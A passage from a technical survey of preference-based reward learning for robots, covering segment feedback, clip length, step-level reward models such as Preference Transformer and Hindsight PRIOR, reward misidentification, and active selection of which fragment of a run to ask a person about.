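Suppose a robot can only walk or fumble. One run has four walking steps and one fumbling step, and scores 2. Another has two walking steps and one fumbling step, and scores 1. The runs differ by two walking steps and one point, so the learner can infer from the total scores alone that a walking step is worth 0.5 and a fumbling step is worth 0.

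This fails if walking and fumbling always occur in the same proportion. Suppose the second run has eight walking steps and two fumbling steps, and scores 4. With a very small λ, the learner gives 0.47 to walking and 0.12 to fumbling. These rewards predict both scores almost perfectly, but they give the robot credit for fumbling. A learner can mistake forks for spoons for the same reason if the two always appear together.

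The agent therefore needs to vary its behaviour. In Efroni and colleagues' practical algorithms, the agent adds random noise to its reward estimates before each run, with more noise where it is less certain, and then follows the policy that is best for the noisy estimates. This technique, called Thompson sampling, leads the agent to try actions whose rewards are still unclear. They proved that the total reward lost over K runs, compared with the best policy, grows roughly with √K, so the average loss per run roughly halves when the number of runs quadruples. The proof covers agents that must also learn how their actions change the world.

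But it requires a finite list of states and actions, and a person whose scores add up. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Efroni and colleagues, however, have a good argument for asking about whole runs, because someone who has to score every step may refuse or lose patience, and an impatient person may give lower scores.

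### Cutting a run into segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied feedback that comes more often than once per run but less often than once per step. They cut each run of H steps into m equal segments, with one answer per segment. Under sum feedback, the answer is the segment's total reward R plus noise. Under binary feedback, it is a thumbs up with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−R)) and a thumbs down otherwise.

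With binary feedback, cutting helps enormously. Du and colleagues' upper bound on the reward lost during learning contains this factor:

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

Here r_max is the largest reward a step can have. They also proved that, given enough runs, no algorithm can avoid a nearly identical factor in the worst case.

For example, suppose runs last 100 steps, with rewards of up to 0.5 per step. An excellent run totals 50 and a weaker one totals 40. Both are almost certain to get a thumbs up, so the answers are little help in telling them apart. If we cut each run into 50 segments, the average reward per segment is 1 in the excellent run and 0.8 in the weaker one. The chances of a thumbs up are then 73% and 69%, a difference that the learner can detect with enough answers.

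| Segments per run | Size of the factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 148 |
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

Other parts of the bound also depend on m, but the exponential dominates when there are few segments, so most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts.

With sum feedback, cutting a run into segments hardly helps. Apart from a logarithmic term, the best achievable loss is the same for one segment as for 100. More segments produce more scores, but each score covers fewer steps. The agent needs accurate estimates of the total reward for a whole run, and for this purpose the two effects cancel out. Simulations with 1 to 100 segments per run matched both results, with the loss falling rapidly under binary feedback and only slightly under sum feedback.

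This result depends on the assumption in Du and colleagues' model that every step contributes its own noise, so a run's scores contain the same total noise however we cut it. Under that assumption, someone who can give scores should give one per run, since further scores take time and add almost nothing. But a person may instead make an error of about the same size on every score. The sum of her scores for ten segments would then have ten times the variance of a single score for the run, so cutting could make the estimate of the total worse.

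The binary result doesn't directly apply to comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference depends only on the difference between the two runs' scores, so comparisons of long runs become predictable only when those scores differ greatly. Also, under Du and colleagues' model, a long, fairly good run is almost certain to get a thumbs up, but a real person might give it a thumbs down for one dropped cup.

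Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to problems with too many states to list by treating rewards as weighted sums of known features (*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*). They found the same contrast between binary and sum feedback. They also let the learner cut runs into unequal segments under binary feedback, but equal segments gave the best guarantee.

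The reason is again that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings become predictable for long segments. In Liu and colleagues' bound, each segment adds a penalty of 1 divided by the slope of the logistic function at that segment's largest possible reward. For a 100-step run with rewards of up to 0.1 per step, two equal halves add about 301 in total, while segments of 90 and 10 steps add about 8,110. But the model assumes that people can judge any segment equally well. It adds no extra penalty if an equal cut falls in the middle of a grasp, even though a person who sees only half the grasp may have no idea whether it will succeed.

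### Consequences outside the clip

A learner trained on short clips can sometimes still handle delayed consequences. In the earlier example of the bad grip and the slip six seconds later, no two-second clip shows both events. But if people dislike the clips that contain the slip, ordinary reinforcement learning can trace the slip back to the grip.

Showing short clips fails when no single clip looks bad. If a robot wipes the same table twice, every clip shows a good wipe. It also fails when the important outcome rarely appears. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared segments of up to three actions in a delivery task. In 72 of the 500 pairs, one of the segments reached an end state early. According to the paper, earlier work had found such segments essential for learning with the summed-reward model in this task. Presumably the other segments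 showed the agent moving around but not what it gained or lost at the end.

People can fill the gap by guessing what comes next. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) includes this guess in its model of how people judge a segment. In the model, a person adds up the segment's rewards, plus her estimate of how well the agent would do afterwards if it carried on in the same way. For a segment of L steps, the estimate has a weight of γ^(L−1), where γ, the discount on later rewards, is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, the weight is 0.91 for a 10-step segment, 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 300. Her answers about short segments therefore depend heavily on her estimate, and any error in it affects them almost in full.

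This favours longer segments. But Assmus and colleagues also point out that many short segments provide more information than a few long ones of the same total length when answers are binary. Consistent with this trade-off, they found in experiments that segments can be too short or too long.

### How long a clip should be

Longer clips tend to give better results in tests that vary clip length with a fixed number of answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which introduced the regret model, compared clips of 1 to 20 steps using computer-generated answers. Longer clips improved learning in most conditions, although the effect ranged from large to none. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps with 300 questions per teacher. The method still worked with shorter clips but did better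 with longer ones, and clip length mattered more than the rule for choosing questions.

These tests make long clips look better than they would in practice, because they ignore the extra time a person needs to watch them. If the tests fixed the amount of human time instead of the number of answers, the best clip length would probably be shorter.

Recent studies with human participants have used clips of quite different lengths. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants watched clips of 50 steps, or about two seconds. They were told to prefer the clip in which a simulated pole swung higher, which is easy to see in two seconds. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of up to 200 steps, because the researchers considered 50 steps too short to assess the behaviour properly. The researchers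 avoided much longer clips because these tend to be harder for reward-learning methods. This was a design decision, so it doesn't show how much the extra length helped.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose to use whole trajectories and acknowledge that this can make credit assignment harder. They simulated the answers, so their experiments don't show how well people judge long runs.

Researchers can also keep clips short and show people what happened beforehand. *PREFAB* did this for emotion labelling, with a preview before each clip. The labels were about as good as those from people who labelled everything, and participants found the work less demanding. But once the clips added up to more than about half of the original recording, watching the previews could take more time than the method saved.

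## Reward models that score each step

A 50-step clip still contains 50 steps that might explain a person's answer. Some researchers have therefore changed the reward model instead of shortening the clip. Their models assume, for example, that earlier events affect how people judge later ones, or that a few moments matter more than the rest. Such a model can predict a person's answers well and still assign credit to the wrong steps.

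### A memory for earlier events

The additive model can't penalize a robot for wiping a table twice, because nothing in the current state records the first wipe. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave the reward model a memory. The trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. At each step, the memory h changes according to what just happened, and the reward depends on the updated memory:

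hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

U = the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁) over all steps

The learner must find both the reward function R and the rule δ that updates the memory. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. In the main experiments, the list had only two numbers. Training minimizes the squared difference between each run's predicted total reward and its label.

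A program, rather than people, labelled each run with its exact total reward, which is much more informative than a preference. Early and colleagues left human labels to future work and noted that comparisons would need a different loss.

In four of the five main tasks, an agent moves around a square and earns reward inside a treasure zone, but the reward also depends on something that can't be inferred from its position. In the Key task, for example, the agent earns no reward in the treasure zone unless it has already collected a key from another zone. In the fifth task, a lunar lander must spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off and hover.

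Since a program defined the reward for every step, the researchers could check the attribution directly. These are the mean squared errors of four networks on the Key task:

| Network | Error on totals | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, one score for the whole run | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, a score for each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with a direct view of the current step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

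The network that scored whole runs predicted totals best, with about one-twentieth the error of the network without memory, but its step rewards were hardly any better. Early and colleagues had to calculate these rewards afterwards from the change in the predicted total at each step, so training never corrected them. The last network did best on average across the tasks.

The researchers also tested the memory with hand-made runs in the Charger task, where the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. As they moved an agent in and out of this zone, the memory tracked the agent's charge.

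On the Timer and lunar lander tasks, agents trained with the best network outperformed agents given the true rewards and hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that some errors in the network's rewards may have made the tasks easier to learn. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the step rewards it was trained on are accurate.

Even a correct step reward may not pick out the step a person would call decisive. In the Key task, the program gives reward only for steps in the treasure zone, so collecting the key earns nothing by itself. A person might well say that collecting the key was what mattered. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to trace the treasure-zone reward back to that step.

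### Weighting steps by attention

To let a few moments outweigh the rest, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave each step a weight w as well as a reward r:

U = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It uses attention to set how much each part of its input contributes to a result. A step's reward depends on the clip up to that point, while its weight depends on the whole clip. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a clip's score is a weighted average of its steps' rewards. The learner puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the rewards and weights together.

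The researchers provided the labels themselves, answering between 100 and 1,000 questions per dataset. They then used the learned rewards to train agents on fixed sets of recordings. For comparison, they trained a standard additive model and a version of Early and colleagues' LSTM on the same answers.

| Tasks | True reward | Additive model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
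| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The robot arm scores are success rates in percent, and the others are relative to an expert's performance. The advantage was largest in the maze, where judging a clip requires knowing which way the robot is heading. An agent trained with Preference Transformer also learned to do double backflips from 300 answers, but one trained with the additive model did not.

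The weights' contribution is hard to isolate because Preference Transformer also uses a different network to calculate the rewards. After training, the learner discards the weights and gives the agent each step's unweighted reward r. If a step has a weight of 0.02, changing its reward from 3 to −3 changes the clip's score by only 0.12, so the person's answers barely constrain that reward. The agent still receives the full difference of 6.

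To check the attribution, Kim and colleagues plotted rewards and weights for example clips. The weights spiked when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. A person could plausibly care about these moments, but the plots don't establish that people based their answers on them.

Kim and colleagues also had a program label clips by their true reward, and its labels often differed from the human ones. In one maze example, the program did not account for the robot's direction, which the person had noticed. The additive model and the LSTM did much better with the program's labels than with human ones, so tests with simulated people can make a method look better than it is.

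### Importance from a world model

Hindsight PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf's method, estimates which steps matter from a world model, a network that learns to predict what the environment will do next, and not from the person's answers. The world model is a transformer, so it gives each earlier step some attention when it predicts the next state. Hindsight PRIOR treats this attention as the step's importance, α. The reasoning is that people watch selectively, and that the steps which best predict what follows also best summarize a run. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) had already used a world model's attention in this way.

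The reward model itself is the ordinary additive one, with an extra term in its loss that pulls each step's reward towards a target:

target for step t = αₜ × (predicted total for the clip)

loss = preference loss + λ × (mean squared gap between rewards and targets)

If a four-step clip has a predicted total of 10 and its steps have attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, their targets are 1, 2, 6 and 1, which still add up to 10.

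These targets can be wrong when a good clip contains a bad step. Attention weights are never negative, so every target has the same sign as the clip's total. If the third step is a fumble that affects everything after it, it may get the largest weight and a target of +6, which only the preference loss can correct.

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six robot arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with a program answering the preference questions. They measured performance during training relative to an agent trained on the true reward. On the arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66, and four other methods averaged 0.53 to 0.56. On the locomotion tasks, it averaged 0.59, and the others averaged 0.48 to 0.55. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of the answers wrong outperformed PEBBLE, the method it builds on, with none wrong.

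The gain depended on using attention to divide each total over the clip. When the researchers spread the total evenly instead, the method did about as well as PEBBLE. The preferences were also necessary. When the researchers made λ so large that the preferences hardly counted, the reward model learned nothing useful, because attention helps to locate important events but contains no information about whether the person liked them.

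The researchers inspected the attention in a few tasks. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it picked out the point where the character began a jump. They don't expect attention to match a person's reward function, since people can care about things that are irrelevant to a world model's predictions. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to learn faster from few answers, but provide little evidence about whether it finds the steps that people react to.

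### Costs from runs to avoid

Collecting examples of bad behaviour is sometimes easier than ranking runs. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with 50 runs marked as risky and 200 unmarked runs, some safe and some risky. It learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, then trains an agent to imitate mainly the unmarked runs with low total costs.

SafeMIL uses multiple-instance learning, but its bags are groups of whole runs. One bag contains K runs from the risky set, and the other contains K runs from the unmarked set. If a fraction p of the unmarked runs are safe, the chance that the second bag contains at least one safe run is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 30% and K at 8, this is 94%. The learner scores each bag by the average total cost of its runs and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the risky bag tends to get the higher score.

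Thresholds on known rewards and costs determined which runs counted as risky, so again no people labelled them. In the six tasks, simulated robots had to obey a speed limit or avoid hazards. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety performance 3.7 times better than the best competing method across the tasks, although a competitor was safer on one navigation task.

They didn't compare the learned step costs with the true ones in their main experiments. In an indirect check on two tasks, they chose what to imitate by the cost of each step instead of each run, and the agents were about as safe and successful as before. This is compatible with accurate step costs, but the two methods would probably also have given similar results if the model had assigned a high cost to nearly every step in the risky runs.

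SafeMIL worked about equally well when the bags contained pieces of runs, even pieces one step long. With one-step pieces, each step effectively gets the label of the run it came from, much like the simple approach that did well in Doran and Ray's tests.

### The 2012 proposal today

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no system that carries out Akrour and colleagues' proposal to score fragments by multiple-instance ranking, though one may exist under another name. The four systems above each have some of the ingredients:

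| System | Bag | Item | Label | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and colleagues | run | step | total reward | program |
| Preference Transformer | clip | step | comparison | the researchers |
| Hindsight PRIOR | clip | step | comparison | program |
| SafeMIL | group of runs | run | risky or unmarked | thresholds on known rewards and costs |

Preference Transformer is the closest of these models to MIRank. Its weights resemble MIRank's, but it uses one network to produce weights for any clip, whether the clip won or lost, while MIRank fits separate weights for the winner of each comparison. Preference Transformer also scores individual steps rather than fragments such as a turn or a grasp.

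Researchers may have had little reason to implement the original proposal once short clips and neural networks became standard. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most preference-based methods still assume that people tend to prefer the run with the higher total reward. Some recent work adds data instead. *Robometer* (2026) learns detailed rewards for robot arms from over a million trajectories, including failed attempts and videos of people. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people give reasons for their preferences, and the model learns to predict both.

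### Different step rewards that fit the same answers

Whichever of these models the learner uses, comparisons still don't show how reward is divided among the steps. Suppose a kitchen robot's run has two steps, a grasp and a carry. In every recording, the robot either grasps cleanly and carries quickly (run A) or grasps clumsily and carries slowly (run B). People prefer A 88% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that A leads by 2. If clumsy grasps and slow carries are worth 0, all of these rewards fit:

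| Clean grasp | Quick carry | Run A | Run B | Clean but slow | Clumsy but quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | −3 |

The four models make identical predictions about A and B, so testing them on new recordings of the same kind can't distinguish them. They disagree only about the unseen runs in the last two columns. A robot trained on the fourth model would learn to carry cups slowly, even though every slow carry in the recordings belonged to a losing run.

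Some of this ambiguity remains no matter how many answers the learner collects. If all clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted preferences don't change. But it can change what the robot does if runs can end early, because the robot earns extra reward for every step it continues.

Attention adds another kind of ambiguity, because different combinations of weights and rewards can produce the same score. In Preference Transformer, each step contributes its weight times its reward. A two-step clip with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 2.5 and 0 scores 2. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards of 10 and 0, it also scores 2, but a plot of the weights peaks at the second step, which contributes nothing.

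A high weight on a step may also reflect an earlier event, since each step's reward depends on everything before it. If the robot grips a cup badly in the third second and drops it in the ninth, a spike at the ninth second could be due to the drop or to the earlier grip.

A related problem affects models that score written reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as a bag and finds that a model could rely entirely on the last item, so it may score the earlier ones incorrectly.

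### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* how much damage wrong rewards can do even when a model predicts preferences well. They trained additive models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A program labelled the comparisons according to the true reward, so the labels contained no human inconsistency.

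| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards rated these bad policies above the good ones, so the training algorithm wasn't at fault. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings, and the reward model learned this correlation. Spinning moved the arm much faster than in the recordings, and at those speeds the small reward for speed added up to a large one.

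In the feeding task, nearly every recording showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of a decrease in the distance between them. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

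When Tien and colleagues removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, performance on the reaching task improved sharply. This didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading feature was also relevant. Hiding relevant features was worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

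Noisy answers also led to much worse behaviour, while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, so small differences in accuracy are a poor way to choose between them.

### Testing and limiting wrong attributions

The most direct test is to change one fragment and leave the rest alone. In the kitchen example, a researcher could show the person a clean but slow run and a clumsy but quick one. If she consistently prefers the clean one, the grasp matters more than the speed, which rules out the second and third models in the table. The reward model can score the same two runs, but its scores only show what the model relies on. Her choices are also needed to tell whether the model matches her preferences.

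One part of a real behaviour can't always be changed on its own. If the robot grips a cup properly, the cup no longer slips six seconds later, so the comparison tests the grip together with its consequences. It can be easier to change the surroundings, for example by moving the task away from the window where the robot always fumbles. *CRED* (2026) generates questions from altered environments and counterfactual reasoning to learn more from each answer.

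Held-out tests are more useful when the test data break correlations that were present in training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) builds six small tasks around such correlations. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Agents in the recordings tend to stop at the goal, so calm water is a good sign that they have arrived. A reward model that gives calm water a high score predicts preferences well, but it also rewards an agent for stopping anywhere.

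Chen and colleagues reduced this confusion by choosing the runs most informative about the reward and fully ranking them. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The evidence is limited because they trained each method only five times per task, and they describe the statistical support as not particularly strong.

Testing the trained agent is also essential, because training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. A person who watched Tien and colleagues' spinning arm would presumably rank it below an arm that reached its target. Adding that ranking to the learner's data would correct this mistake, though further training may expose another.

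The learner can instead avoid relying on step rewards. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that most methods train a model to rank whole segments and then use it to judge single steps, which it never learned to do. PAWS scores a segment as a whole and trains the learner to imitate its actions with a weight proportional to exp(score/λ). With λ at 1, actions from a segment that scores 2 count 7.4 times as much as actions from one that scores 0. In simulated robot tasks with labels generated by a program, PAWS consistently outperformed existing methods. But a fumble in a high-scoring segment gets the same weight as the segment's other actions, so the learner needs other segments to learn that fumbling is bad.

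Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that many rewards fit the answers and look for the decision that does least badly in the worst case. In the kitchen example, let a clean grasp be worth x and a quick carry y, with x + y = 2 and neither below 0. If the robot can do both, it should, and the ambiguity does no harm because no other run scores higher under any of these rewards.

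Suppose that in a new kitchen the robot must choose between a clean, slow run and a clumsy, quick one. If the learner picks a reward that fits and always chooses the clean grasp, it loses 2 compared with the best choice when only speed matters. If it chooses each option half the time, it earns 1 on average whatever x and y are, and its average loss is never more than 1.

Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the learner needs more feedback before anyone should rely on its decision. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the idea to the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. They tested it only in a proof-of-concept experiment.

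## Choosing which fragment to ask about

When a run loses a comparison and several of its fragments could be at fault, the learner can show the person one fragment and ask about it. Akrour and colleagues imagined such questions in 2014 but didn't work out how a robot should choose them. The choice matters because each question takes the person's time. "Active learning" refers to methods in which the learner picks the examples that people label.

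### Asking about single items in a bag

Settles, Craven and Ray, in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, combined active learning with multiple-instance classification. Every bag in their data already has a label, and the learner asks for the labels of a few items. It only needs to ask about items in positive bags, because every item in a negative bag is negative. For a robot, a positive bag would be a run that a person complained about, and the learner would ask whether a particular fragment of it was bad.

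The learner estimates the probability o that each item is positive. It then averages these probabilities to get one for the whole bag, with weights proportional to e^(2.5o) so that likely positives count for more. When it receives an item's label, it adds a copy of that item to the data as a one-item bag. If the label is negative, another item must account for the original bag being positive.

Settles and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the item:

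- **Uncertainty** picks the item with the highest value of 2o(1 − o), which peaks when o is 0.5.
- **Multiple-instance uncertainty** (MIU) multiplies that value by how strongly the item's probability affects the bag's.
- **Expected gradient length** picks the item whose label would change the model most, averaged over the two possible labels.

Suppose the learner gives the three fragments of one bad run probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being at fault, and those of another bad run 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The two fragments at 0.5 are equally uncertain, but only the first run has another fragment that is probably at fault. MIU therefore scores the 0.5 fragment in the second run about eight times as high as the one in the first (0.41 against 0.05).

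One dataset had 1,500 photographs of 25 objects, each divided into about 30 regions, and Settles and colleagues marked by hand which regions showed the object. In the other, each bag held about 50 newsgroup posts, of which only one or two in a positive bag were on the right topic. They measured how often the learner ranked a positive example above a negative one, where guessing would score 0.5. These are the average gains over a learner that asked nothing:

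| Data | Questions | Random | Uncertainty | Expected gradient length | MIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | +0.023 | +0.043 | +0.039 | +0.050 |
| Photographs | 50 | +0.057 | +0.084 | +0.085 | +0.087 |
| Photographs | 100 | +0.068 | +0.092 | +0.095 | +0.090 |
| Newsgroups | 10 | −0.001 | +0.002 | +0.002 | +0.009 |
| Newsgroups | 50 | +0.002 | +0.046 | +0.045 | +0.051 |
| Newsgroups | 100 | +0.008 | +0.055 | +0.055 | +0.058 |

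Choosing questions with a rule instead of at random mattered much more than which of the three rules was used. On the photographs, 50 chosen questions helped more than 100 random ones. On the newsgroups, random questions barely helped, presumably because nearly every answer was "no". MIU did best early on, but its lead over the other two rules was usually not statistically significant.

These results may not fully apply to robots. The item labels were always correct, and the tests on photographs scored the learner's predictions for new bags, not for items. *Bag-Level Aggregation for Multiple Instance Active Learning in Instance Classification Problems* (Carbonneau, Granger and Gagnon, 2017) later focused on classifying the items themselves. A comparison also provides less information than a label, because "worse than last time" doesn't mean that anything went wrong. The learner may first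 have to ask whether something did.

### An example with four fragments

Suppose exactly one of four fragments is to blame, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The learner's uncertainty, or entropy, is the average of log₂(1/p), weighted by the probabilities:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits

If the person never errs, asking "Was it the first?" yields 1 bit, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Asking "Was it one of the first two?" splits the list in half but yields only 0.81 bits, because the answer is probably "yes". The best plan is to ask about the first fragment, then the second, then the third, stopping at the first "yes". This takes 1.75 questions on average.

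If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the same question yields only about 0.53 bits. After a "no", the learner multiplies the first fragment's probability by 0.1, the chance of a mistaken "no", and the other fragments' probabilities by 0.9. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Fragment | Before | After "no" | After "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
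| Second | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty | 1.75 bits | 1.82 bits | 0.62 bits |

A "no" leaves the learner slightly more uncertain than before, because the fragment it most suspected is now less likely and the other three have similar probabilities. The gain of 0.53 bits is an average over both answers. After a "no", the best next question is about the second fragment, which yields another 0.53 bits. Asking about the first fragment again yields only 0.21 bits, even assuming that errors are independent, and someone who misjudged a fragment once may well misjudge it again.

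### Finding the cause or improving the robot

The simplest criterion, asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict, works badly when the person is also unsure of the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the robot tries to eliminate half of the possibilities, it asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same. They proved that under a popular rule of this kind, called volume removal, showing two identical runs counts as an optimal question.

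Information gain corrects for this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the cause)

In the four-fragment example, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Suppose the first fragment is hard to judge, so the person errs on it 30% of the time, but on the second only 10% of the time. The answer about the first is still harder to predict, but asking about it yields only 0.12 bits, compared with 0.41 for the second.

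A question with a high information gain may still not help the robot improve. Suppose the person answers reliably, and the first fragment is the walk across the kitchen, which the robot can't change because there is only one possible route. The robot can practise one fragment before the next run, and fixing the fragment at fault is worth 10 points. Without asking anything, it should practise the second fragment, the grasp, for an expected gain of 2.5 points.

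| Question | Information | Expected gain from practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 2.5 points |
| "Was it the walk?" | 1 bit | 2.5 points |
| "Was it the grasp?" | 0.81 bits | 3.75 points |

The learner finds out more about the cause by asking about the walk, but the answer doesn't help the robot. If the walk was the cause, practice won't help, and if it wasn't, the robot practises the grasp as it would have done anyway. Asking about the grasp is more useful because after a "no", the robot practises the third or fourth fragment instead.

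Expected utility of selection, which APRIL used to choose demonstrations, also scores a question by the behaviour it leads to. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps a list of policies that could still be the best and chooses questions that help tell them apart. It ignores uncertainty that makes little difference to how well these policies would perform.

*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) collects five selection rules in a software library so that researchers can compare them. Volume removal, disagreement and information gain are designed for learning the reward function. The other two, based on regret and Thompson sampling, need fewer answers when the goal is only to find the best run. Learning the reward function is more useful when the learner will have to handle new tasks. For example, knowing that the person dislikes the walk could be useful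 in a kitchen with two routes.

The library can also prepare several questions at once, so the person doesn't have to wait while the learner computes the next one. The highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so answering one makes the others mostly redundant. The library's better methods therefore start with a larger set of good questions and pick a varied group from it. Variety would matter even more for fragments, since overlapping fragments share most of their steps.

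### Questions that people can answer

A fragment may not make sense by itself, as with the second wipe of a clean table. The learner can reduce this problem by asking right after the run, while the person remembers it, or by also playing the few seconds before the fragment. If it ignores the problem and assumes a 10% error rate when the true rate is 30%, it will give the answers too much weight. After a "no" about the first fragment, it would lower that fragment's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, when it should be 0.3.

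When the learner shows two options, the person must also be able to tell them apart. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better achieved a goal, such as making a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. The closer the two clips were in reward, the more often people chose the wrong one. *DAPPER* (2025) let people say that they couldn't tell, and they did so for about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they chose a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough. This is a good reason to offer the option, since it seems to turn many potential mistakes into abstentions.

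Bıyık and colleagues compared questions chosen by information gain with questions chosen by volume removal, testing 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

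Some methods select directly for visible differences. *SENIOR* (2025) prefers clips with plenty of movement and pairs that move in clearly different directions, because a rule based on uncertainty may select a clip in which the robot hardly moves. *CLARIFY* (2025) uses earlier answers to estimate how different two clips must be for people to tell them apart, and favours pairs that differ at least that much. Both rules could miss a subtle fault, such as a grip that is slightly too loose.

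Clips can only differ clearly if the robot's behaviour varies. In PB², Driss and colleagues train three agents at once. One maximizes only the learned reward. A separate network predicts which agent produced a given state, and the other two agents get a bonus for being easy to identify. They get it only while their predicted reward is at least 90% of the first agent's, which prevents them from earning it for behaviour that is merely strange. Each query then pairs clips, usually 50 steps long, from different agents.

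Driss and colleagues used a program to answer the questions. To imitate human error, the program answered at random whenever two clips' rewards differed by less than a set fraction of the larger reward. With perfect answers, PB² performed about as well as QPA, Hu and colleagues' method of asking only about recent behaviour. When the fraction was 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a simulated walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA.

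The diversity bonus was essential. When each agent instead followed its own neural reward model, with no bonus, the three behaved much alike and did about as well as QPA. Results were less consistent on two navigation tasks that used very few answers. In a maze, PB² scored 146 to QPA's 111 after 20 answers, but 19 to QPA's 31 after eight. These scores are averages over five training runs, which varied a lot.

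### The cost of an answer

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the learner stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Suppose we set the penalty at 0.25 bits per question in the four-fragment example, with a person who errs 10% of the time. The opening question yields 0.53 bits, so the learner asks it. After a "yes", the best remaining question yields only 0.21 bits, so the learner stops and identifies the first fragment as responsible with 90% confidence. After a "no", it should ask again.

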